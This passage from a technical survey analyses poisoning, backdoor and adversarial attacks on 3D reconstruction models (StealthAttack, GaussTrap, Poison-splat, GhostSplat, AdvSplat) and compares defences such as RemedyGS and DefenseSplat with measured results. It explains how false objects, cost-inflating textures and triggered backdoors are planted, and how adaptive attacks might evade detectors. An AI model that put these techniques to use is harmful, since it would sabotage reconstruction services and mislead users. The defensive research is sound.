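Normally, the user's own software computes the initial point cloud from the photographs, so a customer who uploads pictures to a 3D service cannot insert extra points. The attack becomes realistic when somebody publishes a dataset that includes the point cloud, as Bui-Huynh and colleagues do for their benchmark. A user who trusts the supplied cloud would then start from the attacker's points.

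Adding the noise requires access to the training program, because its strength has to fall from step to step. If an attacker published permanently noisy photographs instead, the noise would remain in the finished scene and people would notice it. So the version that adds only points is the more credible threat. It needs a poisoned dataset but no control of training, and it succeeded in six of seven scenes without visible harm to the other views.

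IPA-NeRF also needs control of training, because it replaces the training pictures 1,000 times during a standard run. The last set of pictures might work on a new NeRF trained from scratch, but Jiang and colleagues report no such test. Wu and colleagues did test this for their privacy method, so their claim to need only photographs is stronger.

An attacker who controls only the photographs can still exploit colour, which can change with viewing direction. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes CLOAK, an attack in which the training images show a car with one paint pattern from above and another from the ground. Someone walking around the car sees nothing odd. The car has the same shape in all the photographs, so there is no inconsistency in shape for 3DGS to remove.

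This approach is less precise than StealthAttack. According to *ComplicitSplat* (2025), a typical 3DGS model uses nine numbers for each of red, green and blue to describe how a Gaussian's colour varies with direction. So few numbers can describe only gradual changes, which are enough for a difference between the top and the sides of a car but could hardly make a pattern appear and disappear within five degrees. The pattern also needs a real surface to sit on.

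### GaussTrap: handing over the finished scene

GaussTrap assumes an attacker who trains the scene and distributes the finished file. The victim downloads it to avoid reconstructing a large scene and never sees the training photographs. In each short round of training, Hong and colleagues fit the scene first to the false image at the target position, then to clean pictures from neighbouring positions, and finally to the ordinary photographs.

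The false image gets 25 of the 35 updates in each round, or about 71%. In ordinary training on a hundred photographs, each would get about 1%. The extra updates let the attacker overcome the agreement among the other views, which otherwise prevents a single edited photograph from taking effect.

The middle stage repairs views near the target, which otherwise showed artefacts and large black clouds. A clean 3DGS model renders the images for this stage from slightly rotated cameras, much as a clean NeRF does for IPA-NeRF. On the synthetic objects, adding this stage raised PSNR on unseen innocent views from 26.05 to 27.98.

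The false image renders very accurately, averaging 40.85 decibels for the picture of the Earth and 36.23 for "Starry". On nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, where the false images added things such as speed-limit signs, pedestrians and cars to the real view, the average was 37.74. That figure isn't comparable with StealthAttack's 27.04, because Hong and colleagues scored the whole picture, most of which was true, while StealthAttack scored only the false object.

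Hong and colleagues report no scores for an unpoisoned 3DGS model on the same test views, so it is hard to judge how much GaussTrap harms innocent views. A rough comparison is possible for the seven scenes that both they and the StealthAttack team used. GaussTrap's innocent views average 27.4 decibels on those scenes, while the StealthAttack team measured 29.45 for clean 3DGS. If the two set-ups are similar enough, GaussTrap lowers the score for innocent views by about 2 decibels.

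Planting more images costs considerably more. These are the results for the synthetic objects:

| False images | Target views | Unseen innocent views | Neighbouring views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.85 | 27.98 | 30.83 |
| 3 | 37.10 | 24.66 | 25.02 |
| 5 | 33.21 | 22.70 | 23.03 |

The innocent views lose more than 5 decibels when the number of false images rises from one to five, which more than triples the mean squared error, though Hong and colleagues call the degradation slight. StealthAttack lost almost no quality with four targets, possibly because it adds separate objects to the scene instead of replacing whole views. The two groups also used different scenes for these tests.

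The planted image is less remarkable than StealthAttack's because an attacker who controls the finished file can put anything in it. Defenders can learn more from how much work it took to keep the neighbouring views clean.

### Defences that the failures suggest

None of these papers tests a defence. Jiang and colleagues suggest random smoothing or differential privacy, techniques that limit how much small changes in the data can affect a model, but leave testing them for future work. The ways the attacks fail point to simpler defences.

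The defence that takes the least work is to discard a supplied point cloud and compute a new one from the photographs. Structure-from-motion has to find the same detail in at least two photographs to place a point, so an object pasted into one photograph should add no points. StealthAttack failed in all seven scenes when it didn't place its own points in the cloud, with or without noise. The attacker could paste the object into several photographs, but it would then be visible from several positions.

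Taking more photographs should also help, because the attack did so badly at well-covered positions. This evidence is indirect, since the team compared different positions rather than adding photographs around one. The extra photographs need to cover the space between likely viewing positions and the scene, and they have to come from someone other than the attacker.

A user can look for content that only one photograph supports. Several programs already do something like this to remove passers-by. *DualSplat* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the scene once, treats the fragments that fail to reconstruct as signs of a moving object, and masks them in a second fit. *RobustSplat* (2025) delays the growth of new Gaussians so that the early model does not fit passing objects.

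These programs may miss StealthAttack, however, because they look for places where the render disagrees with the photograph, and the placed points make the two agree. Delaying growth doesn't remove points that are there from the start. A better check would be to leave out each photograph in turn, fit the scene from a freshly computed point cloud, and compare the render with the missing photograph. A false object would appear in the photograph but not in the render. For a hundred photographs, the hundred fits would take about 25 hours at the speed the StealthAttack team measured. Leaving out ten photographs at a time would reduce that to two and a half hours.

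Such a check would also flag real objects that only one camera saw, such as a shelf around a corner. It works best with many photographs. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse View Distractor-Free Gaussian Splatting* that existing programs for removing moving objects perform much worse with few photographs, because differences in colour become an unreliable way to detect those objects.

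Someone who has only the finished scene can't run these checks, but can render it from many positions and look for abrupt changes between neighbouring views. Covering a hemisphere around an object at five-degree intervals takes roughly 800 images, or under half a minute at 30 images a second. A room with many places to stand would need far more. Abrupt changes also occur naturally, such as when the camera passes behind a wall, so a person or a second program would have to separate these from the suspicious ones.

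The false points may be easier to find than the view they form. Bui-Huynh and colleagues note that points along the target camera's rays can make the initial point cloud abnormally dense in places.

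## Poison-splat: images that inflate the cost of 3D reconstruction, and three defences

StealthAttack left its victims with a 3DGS model about an eighth of the usual size, whereas Poison-splat makes the model larger. It adds fine texture to the photographs so that 3DGS creates far more Gaussians than the scene needs, which wastes the memory and time of whoever runs the reconstruction. The most obvious victims are companies that turn customers' photographs into 3D scenes. Lu and colleagues name Kiri, Polycam and Spline as examples, although they ran all their tests on open-source software and their own hardware.

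### How detail turns into cost

3DGS adds more Gaussians for more detailed photographs, and Lu and colleagues found that both memory use and training time rise with the number of Gaussians. The attacker's problem is therefore:

choose poisoned pictures to maximise cost(G*),
where G* is the set of Gaussians that best fits the poisoned pictures

This is a max-min problem, because the attacker maximises the cost of a model that the victim obtains by minimising an error. The attacker can't solve it directly, since a cost in gigabytes or minutes gives no gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues first substitute the number of Gaussians for the cost. But that number changes in jumps, as the program clones, splits and deletes Gaussians, so it has no usable gradient either. They then substitute the total variation of the pictures, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

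total variation = Σ √((right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²)

This works because 3DGS tends to use more Gaussians for pictures with a higher total variation.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. A flat grey patch has a total variation of zero. If the attacker raises and lowers alternate pixels by 16 to make a checkerboard, each interior pixel differs by 32 from its right and lower neighbours and adds √(32² + 32²), or about 45, to the total. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels then has a total variation of about 440,000. A sharp edge from black to white down the middle of the same patch would give 25,500. The faint checkerboard's total variation is 17 times as high, even though people would notice the edge much sooner.

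### Giving every view the same texture

The simplest attack raises the total variation of each photograph separately. Lu and colleagues tried this on the indoor scene "room" and got far fewer Gaussians than with their full method. Each photograph had its own noise, so a speck on the wall in one was missing from the next, and 3DGS cannot fit such contradictory details well.

The full method uses a proxy model, the attacker's own 3DGS reconstruction of the clean photographs. The program renders the proxy from a random camera position and alters the render in small steps to raise its total variation, keeping every pixel within the perturbation budget of the original photograph. It saves the result as the poisoned photograph for that position and trains the proxy on it for one step. As the proxy learns the false texture, renders from other positions also begin to show it, so the poisoned photographs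 become more consistent with one another. Poison-splat thus exploits the agreement between views that StealthAttack had to get around.

With no limit on how much the images could be altered, preparing the attack took 36 to 50 minutes for each of eight real scenes, less than the 52 to 84 minutes the victim then spent on training. An attacker could also upload the same poisoned images repeatedly.

### Strength against stealth

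Lu and colleagues repeated the attack with different perturbation budgets. The table gives averages calculated from their results on eight Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. The last two columns compare the poisoned photographs with the originals.

| Largest change per pixel | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (minutes) | PSNR of photographs | SSIM of photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
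| None (clean) | 3.2 | 13.5 | 27 | – | – |
| 8 levels | 3.6 | 15.3 | 29 | 31.2 | 0.82 |
| 16 levels | 7.2 | 26.2 | 39 | 26.3 | 0.60 |
| 24 levels | 10.0 | 37.5 | 47 | 23.1 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 17.3 | 58.4 | 71 | 6.9 | 0.02 |

Poison-splat hardly works when it can change pixel values by at most 8 levels, and two of the scenes used slightly fewer Gaussians than they did with clean photographs. Raising the limit to 16 levels produces about nine times as many extra Gaussians. With no limit, the pictures turn into a tangle of lines that anyone looking at them would reject.

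Lu and colleagues describe changes of 16 levels as minor but don't report testing whether viewers notice them. Volunteers noticed many of the hidden logos described earlier, which used changes of only 10 levels. But fine texture spread over a whole picture may be harder to notice than a logo, and a busy service is unlikely to have anyone checking uploads.

The finished scenes are also slower to view. Average rendering speed on the same eight scenes fell from 131 images a second to 55 when pixel changes were limited to 16 levels, and to 19 with no limit.

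The effect varies widely between scenes. At 16 levels, the number of Gaussians was 3.5 to 4.8 times the clean figure in the four indoor scenes, but only 1.4 to 2.1 times in the outdoor ones. Grass and leaves already have high total variation, so the attacker probably has less to add. In "Palace", a scene from Tanks & Temples, the number of Gaussians didn't grow at all.

Only five of the 38 scenes tested needed more than 24 GB of memory when pixel changes were limited to 16 levels, compared with 23 when there was no limit. Many graphics cards have 24 GB, so an attacker who wants to crash a service with inconspicuous pictures has to choose the scene carefully, and would find it easier to slow the service down.

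Memory use depends on more than the number of Gaussians. "Room" used 80 GB with a limit of 24 levels but 58 GB with no limit, even though the unlimited attack produced many more Gaussians. Lu and colleagues suggest that a better target might be the number of Gaussians overlapping in the same small block of the image. If so, a stronger attack may be possible within the same budget.

### Other software and partly poisoned sets

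In these tests, the attacker and the victim use the same version of 3DGS. Lu and colleagues also gave the poisoned photographs to Scaffold-GS, a variant that stores Gaussians in groups around anchor points. On the eight Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the number of Gaussians doubled at 16 levels, but memory use rose by only 19% and training time by 13%. The texture therefore transfers well to other software, but it may increase memory use and training time less there.

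Another variant, Mip-Splatting, did much worse. With pixel changes limited to 16 levels, most of the same scenes used about 80 GB, all the memory on the card, and one crashed. With no limit on the changes, all of them crashed. Much of the memory use comes from Mip-Splatting itself, whose code for adding Gaussians includes a memory-intensive step. It needed 81 GB for the largest scene even with clean photographs.

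The attack also needs most of the photographs. These are the results for "room" at 16 levels, with the poisoned photographs chosen at random:

| Photographs poisoned | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.5 | 12.3 | 25 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 12.6 | 26 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 14.5 | 28 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 18.8 | 34 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 28.2 | 41 |
| 100% | 7.1 | 46.2 | 48 |

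The realistic attacker is either a customer who supplies the whole image set or an intruder who can alter every image in someone else's. Adding a few poisoned images to another person's upload would achieve almost nothing.

### Why caps and smoothing do harm

A service could refuse to create more than a fixed number of Gaussians. The "Room" scene needs 1.5 million when the photographs are clean. When Lu and colleagues capped the poisoned version at 2 million, memory stayed at 14 GB, but the PSNR of the reconstruction fell from 29.1 to 19.0 decibels. A cap of 6 million raised the PSNR to 28.0 but let memory reach 36 GB, three times the clean figure. Quality suffers because the program can't distinguish false texture from real detail, so the false texture takes up Gaussians that other parts of the scene need.

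A single cap would also harm honest customers, because their scenes vary so much. The clean scenes in these tests needed between 170,000 and 5.8 million Gaussians. A cap of 2 million would limit the largest scene to about a third of the Gaussians it needs, but would still let an attack increase the smallest scene's count more than tenfold.

Smoothing the photographs before training lowers their total variation, but it blurs real detail along with the false texture. Lu and colleagues found that two common filters cut PSNR on a synthetic chair from 36.9 to about 25 decibels. In a later test on two real scenes, the losses were only 0.3 and 0.5 decibels, so the damage depends heavily on the pictures.

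Lu and colleagues count the poor quality of a capped, poisoned scene as a failure of the defence, which is fair if an intruder has tampered with an innocent customer's photographs. But if the customer is the attacker, nobody needs the scene to look good. A cap set just above the largest legitimate scene would then prevent the worst cases without affecting other customers, although an attacker could still waste resources up to the cap. Charging customers for computing time would make that waste expensive for the attacker.

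### RemedyGS: detect, then clean

*RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) spares honest customers by cleaning only the pictures that a detector flags. The team ran Poison-splat on 320 real scenes to get about a million pairs of clean and poisoned pictures, much as LightShed's developers did with Nightshade. They then trained two small networks on the pairs: a detector that learns to recognise the unnatural texture of poisoned pictures, and a purifier that learns to restore the clean versions.

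A purifier trained only to minimise squared error produces blurry pictures, because the error is lowest when the output is an average of the possible originals. The group therefore added a third network that learns to distinguish purified pictures from clean ones, and trained the purifier to produce pictures that this network classifies as clean.

They tested the defence on the same three datasets that Lu and colleagues used, and had taken no training images from them. The table gives averages for the nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes.

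| Photographs and defence | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | PSNR | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 3.2 | 12.1 | 27.5 | 0.22 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 7.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 0.42 |
| Poisoned, smoothing | 1.7 | 9.1 | 26.4 | 0.32 |
| Poisoned, capped Gaussians | 3.8 | 13.2 | 22.6 | 0.44 |
| Poisoned, RemedyGS | 2.5 | 10.6 | 27.3 | 0.27 |

RemedyGS restores nearly all of the lost quality and uses less memory than an ordinary reconstruction. The paper highlights gains of up to 4 decibels over simple defences, but gains over smoothing reach that size only on synthetic objects. On the two sets of real scenes, the average gain over smoothing is 0.8 to 0.9 decibels. The gain over a cap is larger, almost 5 decibels in the table.

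The detector classified 94% to 99% of pictures correctly, depending on the dataset. Its misses do little harm, because leaving up to 10% of a scene's poisoned pictures uncleaned hardly changed the computing resources needed for reconstruction. This agrees with the earlier result for partly poisoned sets. False alarms caused no loss of quality in three of the four clean scenes tested, while the fourth, a synthetic ficus plant, lost 1.1 decibels.

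An attacker might try to escape detection by using a fainter texture. Li and colleagues tested the detector only on stronger textures, which it caught easily. But Poison-splat barely works at 8 levels, so an attacker has little room to make the texture fainter.

The group also tested an adaptive attack, which maximises

total variation + β × mutual information between the clean and poisoned pictures

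The second term, weighted by β, is meant to keep the poisoned pictures closer to the originals. On the synthetic chair, the attack produced about 0.9 million Gaussians. RemedyGS cut this to 0.49 million, almost the same as for clean photographs, and PSNR recovered to about 33 decibels, compared with 35.8 for the clean version.

This test is weak because it covers only the chair and the ficus, and Poison-splat barely affects the ficus even without a defence. The attack also makes no use of the detector or the purifier. An attacker with copies of both could search for a texture that gets past the detector, or one that still produces many Gaussians after purification. An attack of this kind defeated JPEG compression in the captioning experiments, so RemedyGS needs to be tested against one too.

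### Spectral Defense: pruning during training

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, leave the photographs alone and change how 3DGS learns from them. Their method looks at frequency, meaning how quickly brightness or density changes over a distance. Fine texture has a high frequency, and so does a very narrow Gaussian. The method gives each Gaussian a weight:

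S = exp(−2π²·t²·σ²)
weight = (1 − S)²

Here σ is the Gaussian's narrowest width and t is a fixed frequency, set to 8. A width of 0.1 gives a weight of almost 1, while a width of 0.01 gives 0.014. The program multiplies the weight by how often camera rays hit the Gaussian to get a score, and every 100 steps it deletes the 3% to 5% of Gaussians with the lowest scores.

A drawback of the formula is that it gives a thin disc lying flat on a wall the same low weight as a needle that fits false texture, because both are equally narrow in one direction. Only the count of camera rays protects the disc.

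Pruning doesn't stop the model from copying the poisoned photographs, so the method also penalises suspicious texture in the renders. It sorts their high-frequency energy into 36 directions and computes

penalty = 1 − H / log 36

where H is the entropy of the energy across the directions. The penalty is 0 if the energy is spread evenly and 1 if it all lies in one direction. Chen and colleagues found that clean pictures spread their energy fairly evenly, while Poison-splat concentrates it in a few directions. A scene full of railings or window blinds might look suspicious too. Finally, the method penalises total variation, the quantity that the attacker increased.

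On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the average number of Gaussians fell from 7.0 million under attack to 1.9 million, below the clean figure of 3.2 million. Memory use dropped from 24.4 to 11.5 GB. Training time improved less, from 41 minutes to 31, while clean photographs took 25. Against the attack with no limit, three synthetic objects still needed 29 to 32 GB, enough to crash a 24 GB card.

The method improved PSNR by 0.3 to 1.9 decibels on the three Mip-NeRF 360 scenes in the main comparison. It did better than a cap and two existing pruning methods designed to shrink models rather than resist attacks. Without the method's two penalties, the "bonsai" scene kept 65% more Gaussians and lost 1.5 decibels. But the researchers removed both penalties at once, so the test doesn't show how much the directional penalty adds to ordinary smoothing.

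The method has no detector, so it also prunes honest customers' scenes. On clean photographs, it removed between 45% and 77% of the Gaussians. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting quality as competitive, and some of those Gaussians may well have been redundant.

They report no adaptive attack. An attacker could, for example, spread the texture's energy evenly over all directions. The directional penalty would then miss the texture, although pruning and the total variation penalty would still have some effect.

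### DefenseSplat: discarding the finest detail

*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) filters every photograph before training. A wavelet transform splits each photograph into a coarse version and three layers of fine detail, which hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. The method sets the detail layers to zero and rebuilds the photograph from the coarse version. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. The checkerboard in the earlier example would disappear, because every block averages to the original grey.

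To locate the poison, the group measured the share of distinctive points that software could match between neighbouring views. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, poisoning cut this share from 38% to 30% in the detail layers but only from 46% to 44% in the coarse version. The proxy model therefore makes the false texture more consistent across views, but not fully consistent.

Some false texture survives in the coarse version, and 3DGS tends to fit it with long, needle-like Gaussians. The method penalises Gaussians that are too elongated, which improves the results slightly.

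Qiao and colleagues tested the defence on Mip-NeRF 360, eight static scenes from Tanks & Temples, and LLFF, a set of scenes photographed from the front. On Mip-NeRF 360, it cut the number of Gaussians from 5.9 million to 2.2 million and memory from 21.0 to 11.4 GB, while PSNR rose from 25.2 to 27.5 decibels. With Difix3D+, which repairs pictures using a diffusion model, PSNR was 24.5 decibels. Difix3D+ also added new texture in some places and erased real detail in others.

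Like smoothing, the filter affects clean photographs. It lowered PSNR by 0.3 decibels on Mip-NeRF 360 and 0.7 on Tanks & Temples, which most customers would probably accept, but by 3.0 on LLFF. The group used LLFF pictures at a quarter of their resolution, which may explain the larger loss, since the finest layer of a small picture holds more of the visible detail. They also tried keeping any fine detail that matched between neighbouring views, but this raised average PSNR on poisoned photographs by only 0.02 decibels.

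The filter is less effective against stronger attacks, which change more of the coarse version. On two Tanks & Temples scenes, PSNR with the defence fell from 25.0 to 19.4 decibels as the attack strength rose from 16 to 64 levels. Without the defence, it fell from 24.0 to 15.6.

An attacker who knew about the filter could use a coarser checkerboard from the start. If each square covered two by two pixels and lined up with the filter's blocks, averaging would leave the pattern unchanged, with about 60% of the original total variation. Whether it would produce a similar share of the extra Gaussians is untested.

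The group tested Li and colleagues' adaptive attack on the same two synthetic objects, using very many attack steps. DefenseSplat cut the chair's Gaussians from 890,000 to 200,000 and its memory use from 6.1 to 2.3 GB. But the chair's PSNR rose only from 30.1 to 30.3 decibels, far below the 39.1 for clean photographs. The ficus's PSNR rose from 30.4 to 31.7, compared with 38.0 for clean photographs. The filter therefore protected the service from this attack's extra computing load but did little for a customer whose photographs somebody had altered.

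### One scene under each defence

None of the three papers compares its method with the others, but all three tested "bonsai" at 16 levels. Their results without a defence are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Defence | PSNR, undefended | PSNR, defended | Gaussians, defended (millions) | Memory, undefended (GB) | Memory, defended (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RemedyGS | 27.0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 8.7 |
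| Spectral Defense | 27.1 | 29.1 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 12.2 |
| DefenseSplat | 27.4 | 30.8 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 10.5 |

With clean photographs, Li and colleagues measured an image quality of 32.3 decibels, 1.3 million Gaussians and 9.1 GB of memory. All three defences prevent most of the extra resource use on this scene, and RemedyGS produces images closest to the clean reconstruction.

RemedyGS might also lose its advantage, because its networks were trained on this attack. As with LightShed, a private attack with a different texture could get past the detector. DefenseSplat needs no examples of an attack and has no detector to evade, but it removes only the finest detail. A service could run RemedyGS first and apply DefenseSplat's filter only if the number of Gaussians starts to grow unusually fast. Most honest customers would then keep their fine detail, though the service would have to restart training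 on any photographs it filtered.

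## GhostSplat: a backdoor in a reusable 3D reconstruction model

StealthAttack and Poison-splat attack one scene at a time. *GhostSplat* instead describes a backdoor in the weights of a feed-forward 3D model, which many users download and apply to their own photographs. If the input photographs contain a specific faint pattern, the model inserts a false object into the scene or blanks out part of it. One poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can do this to any number of scenes the attacker has never seen.

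### Access to the model and the photographs

The attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on data that includes examples with a trigger pattern, and republishes it, perhaps as "version 2". The attacker must also add the pattern to the victim's photographs before they reach the model, for instance through the software that captures, prepares or sends them.

Getting access to the photographs is probably the harder part. A backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can alter them, because pasting in a convincing object by hand requires knowing the scene and the camera positions to place it correctly in each photograph. The GhostSplat pattern is the same for every photograph, and the poisoned model determines where the object goes.

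### Misleading the match between photographs

The three models tested, pixelSplat, MVSplat and DepthSplat, each received two photographs and their camera positions. To place a Gaussian, a model has to estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel. For every candidate distance, the camera positions determine where the same point should appear in the other photograph. The model compares the two places and favours the distance at which they match best.

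*GhostSplat* gives a simplified account of how the pattern interferes. Let C be the matching score for a distance, ε the strength of the pattern, and G the sensitivity to it that the model acquires during fine-tuning. A false distance beats the true one when

G·ε ≥ C(true distance) − C(false distance)

By this account, a fainter pattern can still work if the attacker makes the model more sensitive to it. The attacker can increase this sensitivity only until the model's ordinary reconstructions suffer. The paper assumes this simple relationship and does not derive it.

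The researchers tested part of this explanation by examining MVSplat's internal calculations on 40 scenes. Where the false object belonged, the pattern raised the probability the model gave to distances near the false one from 1.5% to 8.2%. The change was about 3.5 times as large there as in the background. Neither a different pattern nor the right pattern on the original model had such a concentrated effect. This is good evidence that the pattern affects matching. But 8.2% is still a low probability, so changes in colour or opacity may also help produce the false object. DepthSplat, which supplements matching with distance estimates from each photograph separately, was vulnerable too.

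### Why the object has to be consistent

During fine-tuning, the attacker gives the model training pictures that show what to render when the pattern is present. To make them, the attacker picks a point in space, calculates where it would appear from each camera position, and draws the false object there, so that every picture shows the object at the same point in space.

The attack failed without this agreement. When the researchers drew the object at the same spot in every picture, the success rate was 0%, because a fixed spot corresponds to different places in space as the camera moves. The rate was also 0% when the object appeared in only one of two training views.

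The model produces a single set of Gaussians for all views, so it cannot accurately show an object to one camera and hide it from another facing almost the same way. Single-scene illusions such as StealthAttack exploit places that only one camera can see, but a reusable model would have to find such places in every new scene.

Colour that changes with viewing direction could in principle get round this. In these tests, however, the two training views of the object differed in direction by only about 0.2 degrees, far too little for the gradual colour changes these models can represent. The researchers acknowledge that data with wider angles between views and a model with finer control of colour might allow an inconsistent object.

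### Results on three models

The tests used RealEstate10K, which contains video tours of homes, and ACID, which contains aerial footage of coastlines. The last column gives the range of success rates after the triggered photographs were JPEG-compressed, blurred or resampled.

| Model | Dataset | Attack | Scenes | Success | After processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pixelSplat | RealEstate10K | Delete | 20 | 100% | 100% |
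| pixelSplat | RealEstate10K | Insert | 200 | 96% | 98% |
| pixelSplat | ACID | Insert | 13 | 77% | 77% |
| DepthSplat | RealEstate10K | Insert | 38 | 79% | 74–84% |
| MVSplat | RealEstate10K | Insert | 40 | 75% | 70–75% |
| MVSplat | ACID | Insert | 20 | 67% | not given |

The 96% result is the best supported. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 98% and 99%. The object also appeared in 97% of 998 new views between the input cameras, usually within a couple of pixels of the intended position. The 100% deletion rate comes from only 20 scenes, so the true rate could be as low as about 86%.

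The inserted object was a plain coloured shape. Inserting a sign worked only about 70% of the time, and its lettering came out blurred. "Deletion" left a dark void rather than revealing what lay behind the object, and it changed the geometry. The rendered distance at that spot rose by a median of 1,200%, which could lead a robot to treat an obstacle as open space. The researchers did not test any navigation software.

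The backdoor never activated on clean photographs in the 200 scenes tested, but with a sample that size, the true rate of false activation could still be as high as about 1.5%. A very different pattern didn't activate it either, but the correct pattern shifted by a quarter of a wavelength activated it in 19% of scenes.

The attack can work with the pattern in only one photograph. The object appeared in 56% of new views when the pattern was in the first photograph alone, compared with 5% when it was in the second alone. The first camera matters more because the attacker defines the object's position relative to it. The attack failed mostly in scenes where the cameras were far apart. Their viewing angles differed by an average of 21 degrees when it failed and 7 degrees when it succeeded.

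Fine-tuning made ordinary reconstructions somewhat worse. SSIM fell from 0.940 to 0.897 on DepthSplat and from 0.927 to 0.912 on pixelSplat, but hardly changed on MVSplat. A user who compared the poisoned DepthSplat with the original would have reason to question the drop in quality.

The attack also needs a high poison rate. It failed when the researchers poisoned 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples, but succeeded 75% of the time at 25% and 90% of the time at 50%. All runs were equally long, so the model saw fewer poisoned examples at the lower rates, and longer training might make those rates work. An attacker who does the fine-tuning can choose any rate, but someone who contributes a few scenes to another person's dataset probably could not plant this backdoor.

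### Is the pattern invisible?

The researchers compared several patterns on pixelSplat, using LPIPS as their main measure of visibility.

| Pattern | LPIPS | Success | Survives compression and blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth waves (main version) | 0.11 | 96% | Yes |
| Smooth waves, fainter | 0.07 | 90% | Yes, except heavy JPEG compression |
| Fine checkerboard | 0.16 | 91% | No |
| Coarse checkerboard | 0.23 | 90% | Yes |
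| Random noise | 0.08 | 23–47% | Yes |

*GhostSplat* cites the fine checkerboard as evidence that a very weak pattern is enough. The checkerboard changes each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 40 decibels. Yet its LPIPS of 0.16 is more than twice Nightshade's limit of 0.07 and higher than the main pattern's. The two measures give different results because PSNR depends only on the size of the changes, while LPIPS also depends on their regularity.

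Most people would probably miss a fine texture this faint at normal viewing size. In the tests of hidden logos, most volunteers overlooked changes of 5 brightness levels out of 255, twice as large as these. But GhostSplat reports no test with viewers, and an LPIPS of 0.16 doesn't prove that the pattern is invisible. JPEG compression also cut the checkerboard's success rate from 80% to 10% in a separate test. The fainter wave pattern, with an LPIPS of 0.07 and a success rate of 90%, is therefore better evidence for a stealthy attack.

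It is unclear how visible the pattern used on DepthSplat is, because the paper lists its LPIPS as 0.11 but elsewhere gives 0.17 for the same kind of pattern at the same strength.

Software can find these patterns even when people can't see them. A regular wave produces a peak at one spatial frequency. Because the pattern is identical in every triggered photograph, averaging many of them would blur out the scenes and leave the pattern. A service that handles many uploads could look for these signs, though the researchers did not try it.

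### What restoring consistency cannot remove

A natural defence against false content in 3D is to force the views to agree. *GhostSplat* argues that this cannot remove its payload:

1. Take all the scenes that a given type of 3D model can represent, and render each of them from the same fixed set of camera positions. Call the resulting sets of pictures "consistent".
2. A pure consistency defence receives a set of pictures and replaces it with the closest consistent set.
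3. The feed-forward model always outputs a single scene of the given type, so its pictures are already a consistent set.
4. The closest consistent set to one that is already consistent is that set itself, at a distance of zero.
5. The defence therefore returns the model's output unchanged, whether the scene is true or false.

The argument is valid, and almost true by definition. It is useful mainly because it shows that consistency proves little, since a false chair that looks right from every side is as consistent as a real one.

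However, the argument applies only to defences that use the same type of scene as the model. Forcing the output into a simpler type, such as one with less variation in colour, could change the output. The argument also doesn't cover defences that use other information, for example by inspecting the input for a trigger, judging whether the content makes sense, comparing the scene with a trusted reconstruction, or retraining the model on clean data.

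The input photographs are one such source of information, because they still show the real room under the faint pattern. If a user renders the finished scene from the first input camera, the false object should appear in the render but not in the photograph. The attacker can't easily hide the object from that camera, because the model failed to learn objects that are visible from only some positions. This check needs only one extra render per photograph, but it is untested, and ordinary reconstruction errors would cause some false alarms.

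### Seven defences

The researchers tried seven defences on a poisoned pixelSplat model whose backdoor initially worked about 98% of the time.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Loss of quality on clean photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the median of five views | 98% | not given |
| STRIP | Reduced, no figure given | not given |
| Neural Cleanse | Found the wrong trigger | not given |
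| Filtering out the pattern's frequencies | 0%, or 90% with a shifted pattern | 5.9 decibels |
| Fine-pruning | About 90% | 11 decibels |
| Gentle fine-tuning on clean data | 60–80% | None |
| Stronger fine-tuning on clean data | 0% | None |

Taking the median of five views is a practical version of the consistency defence. As expected, it completely removed an artificial object that appeared in only one view but had no effect on GhostSplat's object.

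STRIP and Neural Cleanse were designed for classifiers. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with other images and checks whether the output stays unusually stable. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that triggers the backdoor, but the change it found here was larger than the full brightness range of the image. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean inputs seldom use. Here it ruined the reconstructions without removing the backdoor.

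Only the stronger fine-tuning, which used three times the learning rate of the gentle version, removed the backdoor without an obvious drawback. It does require computing time and clean scenes, and many people download a finished model to avoid needing either. The researchers tested it on one checkpoint, against an attacker who had not prepared for it. PoisonLoRA trained its backdoor to survive later changes to the weights, and a GhostSplat attacker might be able to do the same.

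The list also omits DiffPure and RemedyGS, the purifiers that worked best in earlier cases. They rebuild an image more thoroughly than compression or blurring does, so they might destroy the pattern.

### AdvSplat: altering only the input

GhostSplat's pattern did not produce the false object in the original model. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker can do to a model with no backdoor by altering only its input, not its training data or weights. For each pair of photographs, the software searches for a small change that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible.

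The table shows PSNR on RealEstate10K when each pixel is changed by at most 8 brightness levels. For the last column, the attacker prepared the photographs using each of the other two models, and the column shows the more damaging result.

| Model | Clean photographs | Attacker has the model's weights | Attacker used another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DepthSplat | 21.1 | 6.8 | 20.1 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.5 | 8.8 | 22.0 |
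| AnySplat | 18.9 | 10.2 | 17.9 |

An attacker with the weights can wreck the reconstruction using changes that barely affected 3DGS in the Poison-splat tests.

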